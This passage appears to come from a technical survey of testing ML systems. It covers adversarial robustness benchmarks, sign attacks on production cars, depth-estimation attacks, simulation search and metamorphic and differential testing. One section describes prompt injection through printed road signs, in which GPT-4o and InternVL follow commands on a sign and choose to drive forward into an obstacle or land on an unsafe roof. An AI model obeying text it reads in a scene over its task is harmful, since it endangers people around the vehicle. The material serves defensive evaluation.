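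Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack, and researchers have since adopted it as a standard. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence with FGSM, two lengths of PGD and another gradient attack, and then with AutoAttack as the most reliable measure. A drawback of using a fixed set of attacks is that developers can tune a defence until it passes.

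The battery also assumes a classifier with many classes. The X-ray tool might only distinguish "urgent" from "routine", which leaves one wrong class to aim at instead of nine. The second attack's cost function uses the third- and fourth-highest scores, which a two-class tool doesn't have, so a tester would have to substitute something simpler, such as the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one.

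### How a defence can hide its gradients

Most of the large corrections came from defences that made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool. Croce and Hein explain one way this happens. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. If a network gives the correct class a score of 2 and the only other class a score of 1, the standard conversion into probabilities makes p = 0.73, which leaves a usable gradient. If the developer multiplies all scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but p now differs from 1 by e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient then vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow.

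One published network behaved almost exactly like this. It labelled 81.30% of ordinary images correctly, and APGD with the usual cost barely reduced that, to 79.67%. The other three attacks brought it down to between 40% and 48%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, PGD began to work as well. (The developers had not been misled. They had reported 43.17%.) The second APGD attack avoids the problem because its cost is a ratio of differences between scores,

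−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_t that of the target class, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged.

In other cases the published figure was far too high. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, but two of the four attacks reduced it to zero. Another had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB, which relies on gradients, did not fool this model on any image, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, cut its accuracy to 20.44%. The four attacks together cut it to 18.50%.

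Several signs give such a defence away, and a tester can check them cheaply:

- An attack without gradients does better than one with them, although it has less information.
- A large share of the gradient's entries are exactly zero, or the result changes when the tester rescales the scores.
- One-step FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, which should be at least as strong when it works properly.
- Robust accuracy stays high at an absurdly large budget. With ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A result above that means the attack has failed.

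No single attack is safe to rely on, because each of the four fell short of the best attack's result on at least one model. The shortfall reached 89 percentage points for APGD with the usual loss function, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but never exceeded 12 for the second APGD attack.

Croce and Hein cite earlier re-evaluations that found the same problem, including those by Carlini and Wagner in 2017 and by Athalye and colleagues in 2018. In these, stronger or adapted attacks broke most of the defences proposed until then. Researchers drew up guidelines for testing in 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong.

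### Adapting the attack to the defence

A tester designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of how the defence works. Defences that add randomness, for example, require such attacks because the network's output varies from run to run, so a gradient from one run points partly in a random direction. Croce and Hein therefore averaged 20 gradient calculations at each step, and made Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They dropped FAB because it stops so close to the boundary between two classes that slight randomness undoes the misclassification. In seven of nine tests of randomised defences, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure, including one where it was 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

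The tester also has to adapt the attack to other defences. If the software compresses an image before classifying it, the compression may have no usable gradient, and the tester can use a smooth approximation of it to calculate the direction of each step. If a second program rejects suspicious images, the attack has to get past both programs, so the tester includes the second program's alarm score in the quantity that the attack optimises. An attack on the classifier alone would make the combination look safer than it is.

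This work is slow, and its outcome depends on the tester's skill. RobustBench therefore restricts which defences it accepts. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often hinder gradient attacks without improving robustness much. They also invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

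### Where robust accuracy stands

The most-used leaderboards cover CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The table shows the most robust model listed on RobustBench for each dataset.

| Images | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |
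| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9 |

RobustBench lists conventionally trained networks with accuracies of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and 76.52% on ImageNet on unmodified images. Their robust accuracy is 0.00% on both datasets. Nearly all of the robust models get their robustness from adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

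Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard was steady for several years and then stopped. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison reached 59.53% accuracy under attack, and the current leader dates from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 RobustBench models, noted in July 2026 that the newest was also from 2024. It gives some models higher figures than RobustBench does, including 75.28% instead of 73.10% for a CIFAR-10 network called MeanSparse. This is probably because Bunzel used the AutoAttack results, while RobustBench lists the lowest known accuracy. If so, later attacks lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by about two points beyond the AutoAttack result.

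Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading CIFAR-10 network on 500 million image samples, most of them synthetic. They also trained many smaller networks to estimate what more computing power would achieve. The estimated curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This estimate extrapolates far beyond anything they trained, but it suggests that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

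The gap in the table is the difference between a model's accuracy with and without an attack. A developer also needs to know how much less accurate the robust model is than a conventional one when there is no attack, and papers rarely report this. Bunzel found an average loss of 17.9 percentage points on ImageNet relative to the best conventional model, but that comparison mixes the effect of robust training with differences in network design. The average loss was 8.5 points relative to conventional networks of the same design. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure, 7.6 points, is less certain because Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half of the models.

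These averages allow a rough calculation of when the trade is worth making. Bunzel's 30 ImageNet models have a mean robust accuracy of 46.7%, and a conventional network has about zero. If f is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, the two kinds of model make equally many errors when

8.5 · (1 − f) = 46.7 · f,

which gives f ≈ 0.15. Below that share, the conventional network makes fewer errors overall. Few systems will face attacks on 15% of their inputs, so a count of errors favours the conventional network almost everywhere. But attackers choose the inputs that do the most harm. A road camera that misreads a few more signs at random may be safer than one that reliably reads 80 outside a particular school, and the hazard analysis has to supply those weights.

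### Medical images and models that read text

The same attacks work on any input made of continuous numbers, including X-rays. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite an example in which noise too faint for a person to see led a model to label moles as malignant.

The budget needs to be reconsidered for X-rays, however. Many X-ray machines record 4,096 levels of grey instead of the 256 in an ordinary photograph, so the ImageNet budget of 4/255 would permit a shift of 64 levels. That could hide or imitate a faint lung marking, and the model would then be right to change its answer. It is sensible to show radiologists images altered at several budgets and choose a budget at which their readings stay the same.

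With a model that takes both an image and text, the attacker can choose a whole sentence as the target. The attacker then minimizes the sum of −log p over the words of that sentence, where p is the probability the model gives each word, given the altered image and the preceding words. PGD can use the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels to adjust the image. Bartoldson and colleagues point to research from 2023 in which altered images controlled what a generative model produced, and to doubts in that literature about whether anyone can make such large models robust at an affordable cost. The text input needs a different search because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. The tester has to try substitutions and then decide whether each new answer is wrong or merely phrased differently.

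### The dispute over norm-bounded tests

Measures such as ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ are called norms, so the standard tests are norm-bounded. Critics object that real attacks and natural conditions do not stay within such bounds. Stickers and fog fall outside them, as do sunglasses worn to mislead a face-recognition system. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The conventional network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three norm-robust networks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

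Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, though. Croce and colleagues add that it helps on average across the full range of artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise. One norm-robust CIFAR-10 network they list scores 82.82% over that range, compared with 73.46% for a conventional one. The only norm-robust ImageNet network they list scores slightly lower than a conventional one, 36.09% against 39.48%, although the two differ in design. An engineer therefore can't infer from robust accuracy whether a network will do better or worse in bad weather.

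A different criticism is that the bounds don't match human perception. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong and showed them to three members of the research team and to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid. In some the object had become unrecognisable, and in others the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figure is uncertain, because the only human raters were three members of the team that built the network, and because CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of them even without an attack. Still, the result suggests that for roughly 7% of the 10,000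 images in the standard test, the answer counted as correct is one that a careful person would not give.

Defenders of norm bounds reply that they set a minimum requirement that anyone can measure. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a digital image with 256 brightness levels discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than that. A model that fails such a test has a defect, whatever attackers do. The requirement is also exact enough that laboratories can repeat each other's tests and mathematicians can attempt proofs.

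That argument is very strong at 1/255 and weaker at 8/255, where it depends on the claim that people would still see the same object. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images are exceptions to that claim. Meeting a minimum requirement also doesn't show that a model is ready for use. Ben Braiek and Khomh's definition of robustness requires developers to state which changes they tested and how much accuracy loss they will tolerate, and a norm with a budget covers only one narrow kind of change.

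Projected gradient descent can also handle perturbations that aren't defined by a norm bound. It needs a set of allowed changes and a way to bring back an image that goes outside them. For the road camera, a tester can let the attack change pixels to any colour inside a patch covering a tenth of the sign, but not change any pixels outside it. The projection then restores everything outside the patch after each step. This test is much closer to an attack with a printed sticker, although it still leaves out the effects of printing, daylight and the changing distance of an approaching car.

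## Testing the whole system in simulation and on the road

A sticker that makes a network misread a 30 speed-limit sign as 80 does not necessarily make the car speed up. Several other programs process the network's output before it affects the accelerator, and any of them may discard the error.

The network's detections usually go to a tracker, which links those in successive frames into a single object. Suppose the tracker accepts an object only when the network detects it in at least three of five frames. If the network misses a real pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the tracker rejects the pedestrian in only 0.9% of five-frame windows. It accepts a phantom that appears independently in 10% of frames equally rarely. Radar or a second camera may reveal the first camera's error, unless the same fog affects both. A map that stores speed limits lets the car reject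 a speed-limit reading of 80 outside a school, though the map won't include roadworks that began that morning. The planning software decides how the car responds to each object, and missing a cyclist who is riding away behind the car doesn't affect that response.

These programs can also cause failures of their own, as when Waymo cars detected stopped school buses but drove on. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* therefore uses 21 papers to classify attacks on automated vehicles by the whole chain from altered input to system-level failure. A tester has to run the complete system to find out where a chain breaks.

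### Altered signs and production cars

Claims that altered signs can fool cars on sale go back to at least 2019, when Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that printed speed signs had misled a production car's sign recognition in drive-by experiments. Two later attack papers also tested their signs on one vehicle model each, while Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four vehicle models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

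The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers don't reveal which results belong to which car. Two of the cars recognised STOP signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which gave five functions to attack. The team rebuilt three published methods that use stickers to hide a sign from recognition software. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two publicly available networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether the same stickers also fooled the cars. There were 30 combinations of function, method and network, and the team drove past each altered sign three times.

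In 28 combinations the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two it failed every time. Both failures involved the STOP-sign function of the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. The attacks' average success rate was 6.67%. The papers that introduced them had reported an average of 51.6% against research networks other than those used to make the stickers.

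The published figures didn't even predict which attack would do best on the cars. The method with the highest figure, 89.8%, failed on all four, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial vehicle. The method with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. So a product may be vulnerable to an attack that did poorly on research networks.

With only three runs per combination, the true success rates are uncertain. At 95% confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The team also drove only on sunny afternoons, on the empty roof of a car park. They estimate that their sample represents at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they counted every car sold by the five brands, which assumes that each brand used one system in all its models.

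### How a memory for signs changes the result

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of an ordinary sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A tracker typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most, so the researchers inferred a separate design, which they call spatial memorization, in which the car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed that position.

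With such a memory, the car needs only one clear detection to defeat an attempt to hide a sign, but a single false detection is also enough to make it register a sign that isn't there.

Suppose a car sees a sign in 20 frames as it approaches, and the outcome in each frame is independent. A sticker that hides the sign in 90% of frames hides it in all 20 only 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. A fake sign that the network detects in 10% of frames is detected at least once 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of the time. Real frames resemble each other, which moves both results towards the single-frame rates. If every frame in an approach had the same outcome, the sticker would work on 90% of approaches and the fake sign on 10%.

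The metrics that Wang and colleagues propose use stretches of road instead of single frames. Let d be the distance at which the network normally detects the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The car then has m = d/(v·t) chances to store it. The tester divides the distance d into n equal stretches and measures the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack works in each. The estimated success rates against the whole system are

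SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n) for hiding a sign, and

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n) for making a fake one appear.

If f equals x in every stretch, these become xᵐ and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, the formulas used in the illustration. They still assume that the m chances are independent.

The researchers applied the first formula to the three hiding attacks, this time giving each attack full access to the network it targeted. The best attack had an average success rate of 87.1% over all frames, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 45.1%. The rates for the other two attacks fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The last attack hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so a car with memory would almost certainly have stored the sign at that distance.

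The choice of metric can reverse a comparison. Wang and colleagues compared a hiding attack with a fake sign, both proposed in the same earlier paper. When they counted frames, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective. When they took into account that the system remembers signs it has detected, the fake sign did better, by 87.6% to 45.1%. Because of this memory, a defence against hiding needs to work only once during an approach, whereas one against fake signs has to work throughout.

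The team ran the rooftop test at 5 mph for safety, which may have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Under the formula, with d = 30 metres and t = 1 second, a car at 35 mph has about two chances to store the sign, but a car at 5 mph has 13. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would then succeed on 82% of approaches at 35 mph and 24% at 5 mph.

Memory does not explain all of the results either. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its STOP-sign function, while the car that failed had memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and do not identify the other causes.

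They also didn't test attacks that change one sign into another, such as the 30 that is misread as 80. If a later reading replaces the stored one, such an attack has to work close to the sign; otherwise it has to work when the car first recognises a sign. A developer can look up which rule the software follows and test the matching part of the car's approach most thoroughly.

### Text in the scene that a model takes as an instruction

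Some research vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The developer's program might send it six camera views and ask what the car should do next. The model processes any words on signs in those views along with the developer's instructions, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. An attacker could exploit this by putting instructions on a sign. Such attacks, called prompt injection, were already familiar from chatbots.

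*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with misleading commands on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B. A search program chose the wording and appearance of each sign. The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks the model a chain of questions about a scene and then asks it to choose an action, such as stopping or turning. In the drone test, the model had to choose between a safe and an unsafe roof for an emergency landing. A third test used the camera of a small robot car in a university corridor, where a second robot blocked its way and a printed sign carried a command to go on.

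The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The driving and landing figures come from images the search program had not used.

| Test | Model | With the sign | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, edited street photographs | GPT-4o | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| DriveLM, edited street photographs | InternVL2.5 8B | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Drone landing, simulated images | GPT-4o | 71.4% | 0% |
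| Drone landing, simulated images | InternVL2.5 8B | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 54.3% | 17.4% |

On the images that the search did use, the figure for DriveLM with GPT-4o was almost the same, at 81.8%. For the drone landing, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports 68.1%, as does the paper's introduction, but the results in the paper's current version give 72.75% for GPT-4o.

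As the last column shows, InternVL gave the dangerous answer on the street photographs a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. That error rate makes the model unfit to drive even without an attacker.

In one robot-car example, GPT-4o's answer included a warning that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign. The model would have passed a test that checked only whether it had recognised the obstacle.

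In most of these tests no vehicle moved. The researchers scored the model's answers to single images, including those from the robot's camera, so no tracker or second sensor could correct an error. The exception was a landing test in a flight simulator, where the model's decisions steered the drone. The drone always landed on the safe roof when the sign was absent, but with the sign present the model chose the unsafe roof in 92% of flights.

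Distance also limits these attacks. In the real-world tests of *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), signs succeeded more than 80% of the time overall, but less often from further away because the letters became too small to read. This limit matters more for a car than for a slow robot, because a car has to start braking while the sign is still small in the image.

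None of these experiments tested a car on sale. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, thinks the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing automated vehicles, but finds it more alarming than stickers on stop signs because a model may follow the text despite other safeguards. The experiments can't show whether this would happen, because they had no radar or independent emergency brake for the model to override.

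Making the model ignore text would cause other failures. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes an unprotected model that was told to drive forward and drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign. Burbano and colleagues add that road workers sometimes use signs to give drivers safety-critical information. Testers therefore need to report separate error rates for scenes with signs the car should obey and scenes with signs it should ignore.

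### Patterns that mislead depth estimation

A stereo camera estimates distance from the shift of an object between two images. With lenses 30 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 0.3 × 1,000 / 10 = 30 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels line up the stripes almost as well, so the program may estimate the distance as 15 or 7.5 metres instead of 10.

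The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes tests of visual patterns that mislead perception systems, in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed test site. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The announcement says that several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models were vulnerable, but it doesn't name them or give success rates. The full paper is due at a conference in November.

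Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect, so a developer should test for it even if nobody would attack the car.

In *DepthVanish* (2025), Xing, Cao and colleagues found that repeated textures that had misled depth programs when added to whole digital images did poorly as physical patches. In one example, the program estimated that a plain repeated patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres away. The Florida team reports that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place, so the effect probably depends on the particular pattern, its position and the program.

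According to *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), camouflage patterns on an object made a complete driving software stack miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

The two lenses of a stereo camera don't count as independent sensors in a hazard analysis. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports an experiment with a commercial stereo camera in which a scratch on one lens distorted the depth estimate even though the other lens was clean. The program needs both images to calculate a distance, so damage to either lens can distort the result. None of the three defences tested was sufficient. Adversarial training failed once the attacker recomputed the attack against the retrained model. The paper suggests inspecting the lens, which would also find accidental scratches.

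### Searching for failures in simulation

Road tests are too slow and dangerous for most of this work. A simulator can repeat the same crash a thousand times with small changes if it runs as a closed loop, in which the car's actions determine what its camera sees next. In an open-loop test, the system answers questions about recorded images, and its answers don't affect the next image. *ICR-Drive* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests of driving models that follow spoken or written instructions, because a small misunderstanding can grow into a wrong route or a traffic violation.

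For the pedestrian hazard, a simulation campaign might go as follows.

1. The engineers write down the operating conditions in which the car may drive itself, for example city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or at dusk, on dry or wet roads.
2. They turn the hazard into a scenario with adjustable parameters. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the simulator can vary the car's speed, the distance, the walking speed, the brightness of the clothing and the height of the sun. They exclude cases that no software could handle. At 50 km/h the car from the earlier example needs about 21 metres to respond and stop, so a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead tells them nothing about the camera.
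3. They choose a score, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, with the impact speed as a negative score after a collision. A graded score is better than pass or fail because it distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable stop.
4. A search program looks for the lowest score. Ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 combinations, which would take 35 days at 30 seconds each. The program might instead run 100 random combinations, keep the 10 worst, draw the next 100 mostly from their neighbourhood, and repeat.
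5. The engineers vary each failure slightly. If the crash disappears when the sun moves by one degree, it may be a quirk of the simulator's graphics. If it persists over a wide range, it deserves a place on the test track.
6. They replay selected cases on the track with a dummy pedestrian, and record when the camera detected it, when the brakes engaged and how large the gap was.

The search in step 4 is a form of the cross-entropy method. Burbano and colleagues used it to choose their signs, describing the possibilities in a language called Scenic and searching them with a program called VerifAI. The same approach works with pedestrians and sunlight as parameters.

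A search of this kind finds bad cases but doesn't show how common they are. If 60 of the last 100 runs end in a collision, that reflects which scenarios the search selected. To estimate a failure rate, the engineers have to sample parameter values as often as they occur on real roads, or correct for the difference afterwards. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that write out their reasoning, makes a similar distinction. It first searches many corrupted instructions to see how far someone could manipulate the model, then applies one random corruption at each step of a simulated drive to measure the practical effect.

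Simulators can also hide delays. *DrivingBench* (2026), which tested vision-language models in a real Toyota Corolla, notes that robots in earlier physical experiments waited for each answer. A car can't do this, because at 50 km/h it covers 28 metres during a two-second delay, more than it needs to respond and stop in the pedestrian example. The simulated car must therefore keep moving while the model computes.

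### Whether simulated failures happen again on a track

The attack studies give mixed evidence on whether effects found on a computer persist in the physical world. Repeated textures lost most of their effect in the tests by Xing and colleagues, whereas the effect of a scratched lens carried over from computer-generated images to real cameras. With GPT-4o, misleading signs worked about as well when printed as when edited into photographs, though the scenes and tasks differed. Large printed letters survive changes of light and angle that would destroy a faint pixel pattern, which may explain part of the difference. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tests its patterns on recorded driving images, then in a detailed simulator, then as physical objects. Testing in stages like this shows at which step an effect disappears.

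None of these studies measured the share of simulated crashes that happen again when the team replays the same scenario on a track, which is what a developer most needs to know. That share depends on the simulator, the car and the scenario, so a developer can't safely apply a figure from one project to another. Limited track time also makes the share hard to measure precisely. If 12 of 20 simulated crashes recur, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 36% to 81%.

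The team should also replay on the track some scenarios that the simulated car passed, to find crashes that the simulator missed. These are more serious than crashes that occur only in the simulator, which take up some engineering time. If the team picks 20 passed scenarios at random and none fails on the track, up to 14% of the passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. When the track and simulator results differ, engineers can use the recordings from step 6 to find where the two runs began to differ. If the real camera detected the dummy half a second later than the simulated one, for example, they should correct the simulated images and run the search again.

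## Generating tests when the correct output is unknown

A driving simulation contains the exact position of every pedestrian, so a program can tell whether the car hit one. Recordings from real use lack this information. A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 108,000 in an hour, and a person who spends ten seconds on each would need 300 hours to label them. Even experts find some inputs hard to label. According to Pei and colleagues, a security professional may have to run a suspicious program in isolation to find out whether it is malicious. Testers can also create millions of new inputs, for instance by adding rain to photographs, but these are unlabelled too. The difficulty of determining the correct output for each test input is called the oracle problem.

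Partial rules, such as the limit on a pedestrian's height, catch only some errors. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes two other ways to check an output. Metamorphic testing compares the answers a model gives to related inputs, and differential testing compares the answers several models give to the same input.

### Comparing answers to related inputs

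A metamorphic relation is a rule that says how the output should change, or stay the same, when a tester changes the input in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018), which presents a testing tool for steering networks, defines it formally. Let p be the program, f_I a change to the input and f_O the expected change to the output. Then, for every input i,

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)).

One of its examples is a program that calculates sines. Since sin(−i) = −sin(i), a program that returns 0.479 for 0.5 should return −0.479 for −0.5. A tester can check this without knowing the sine of 0.5.

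For a steering network, f_I might mirror the road image and f_O reverse the steering angle. Adding light rain should leave the angle almost unchanged. With the note-writing tool, a minute of small talk added to the recording should not affect the list of drugs, but replacing "5 milligrams" with "10 milligrams" should change that dose and nothing else. (Changing only the patient's sex is a test for bias.)

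The relation must hold for the task. Mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the wrong side of the body, which a radiologist would report as abnormal, so the ranking tool could be right to respond differently to the mirrored image.

Even a correct relation leaves many errors undetected. A sine program that returns zero for every number satisfies the rule above, and a network that always steers straight ahead passes both the mirror test and the rain test. Metamorphic tests can therefore supplement a labelled test set but not replace it.

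### DeepTest and its false alarms

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the method to three networks from a public self-driving competition run by the education company Udacity. The networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had come second, third and sixth. Each calculates a steering angle from camera images. The test has four steps:

1. Take a recorded road image, together with the angle that the human driver chose.
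2. Alter the image by changing its brightness or contrast, blurring, shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating it, or adding rain or fog with photo-editing software.
3. Run the network on the altered image.
4. Report an error if the network's angle is too far from the driver's.

"Too far" needs a definition, because a driver can safely choose any of several similar angles. The tool accepts an angle if

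(θ_driver − θ_altered)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ sets the tolerance. A low λ produces false alarms, and a high one misses errors. The angles are on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, the largest angle in the data. With λ = 5 and an MSE of 0.06, the value listed for Chauffeur, the network's angle may differ from the driver's by √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or about 14 degrees. At that setting the tool reports only gross errors. It also still depends on the driver's recorded angle, though one recorded angle is enough for any number of altered images.

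With the tolerance λ set to 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors, but that number depends heavily on λ. For rain, it reported 6,133 errors at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10 for the same networks. Almost two-thirds of the 6,339 errors came from Rambo in artificial fog. Rambo works from the differences between three consecutive images, so it may have responded to the way the fog filter altered those differences. Only recordings in real fog could show whether it has the same trouble there.

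False alarms arise when an alteration changes the right answer. Rotating an image by 30 degrees, for example, changes the road's direction in the image, so a driver might well steer differently. Tian and colleagues therefore discarded a simple alteration, at a given strength, if it changed the network's mean squared error by more than a set amount (0.03 for the count above). They did not apply this filter to rain, fog or combined alterations. They then inspected the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms. The share was 8% for simple alterations and under 1% for fog. They describe this inspection as subjective and approximate.

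The filter has a serious drawback, because it uses the network under test to decide which tests are valid. If a network failed on nearly every darkened image, its mean error would rise sharply, and the filter would discard darkening as an invalid test, hiding a serious failure from the tester. Asking people whether the correct angle has changed avoids this problem but requires some labelling.

### Comparing several models

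*On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls differential testing a pseudo-oracle. A disagreement between the systems being compared reveals an error only if just one answer can be right, and the systems can also agree on a wrong answer.

Pei and colleagues' DeepXplore doesn't wait for disagreements to turn up. It searches for them with gradients:

1. Start from an input that all the networks assign to the same class, such as a photograph of a car.
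2. Pick one network at random.
3. Change the input so that this network's score for "car" falls while the other networks' scores for "car" stay high.
4. Restrict the change to something realistic, such as darkening every pixel by the same amount.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chosen network disagrees with the others.

The quantity that step 3 increases is

Σ F_k(x) − λ₁ · F_j(x) + λ₂ · f_n(x).

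Here F_j(x) is the chosen network's score for the original class, and the sum adds up the other networks' scores for it. The last term is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

The tool started from 2,000 inputs for each network and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, taking less than a second per disagreement on average. It found 1,968 for one digit classifier, even though that classifier had labelled 98.59% of its test images correctly.

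A disagreement between networks doesn't show which one is wrong. With three or more networks, the majority's answer can be used as a provisional label. But the majority may be wrong, and some altered images have no clear answer, so a person still has to look at a sample.

Comparing networks cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. Pei and colleagues argued that this is a minor problem because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But their own three driving networks were all versions of one Nvidia design, trained on the same recordings. If those recordings contain no snow, all three networks may well fail in snow. It is better to compare models that differ in both design and training data.

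Comparing a model with a nearly identical one is also unproductive. DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training data differed by one image out of 60,000. For clinical notes, a tester could have two unrelated language models draft a note from the same recording and compare only the drugs, doses and allergies, since the wording will always differ.

### Measuring how much of a network the tests reach

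Both tools use neuron coverage to decide which new inputs to generate. For a set of tests T, a network with neurons N and a threshold t,

NC(T) = (number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons in N).

The table shows this for a network of four ReLU neurons with two inputs, a and b, and a threshold of zero. The tester adds the three tests one after another.

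| Neuron | Sum before the ReLU | a = 0.5, b = 0.2 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 0.9, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2a − 3b + 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | −a + 2b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | a + b − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 − a − b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage so far | | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

A fourth test with a = b = 0.1 activates neuron D and brings coverage to 100%, although four tests can hardly have examined everything this network might do. If the tester raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5, the first three tests cover no neurons.

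Later criteria require more than a single activation. In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed a set of them called DeepGauge. One, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Suppose neuron A produced outputs from 0 to 1 in training, and k = 5. The three tests gave outputs of 0.5, 0 and 0.1, which fall into two of the five sections, so neuron A is 40% covered. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs above or below the training range, where unusual behaviour seems more likely. Other DeepGauge criteria record which neurons in each layer are the most active.

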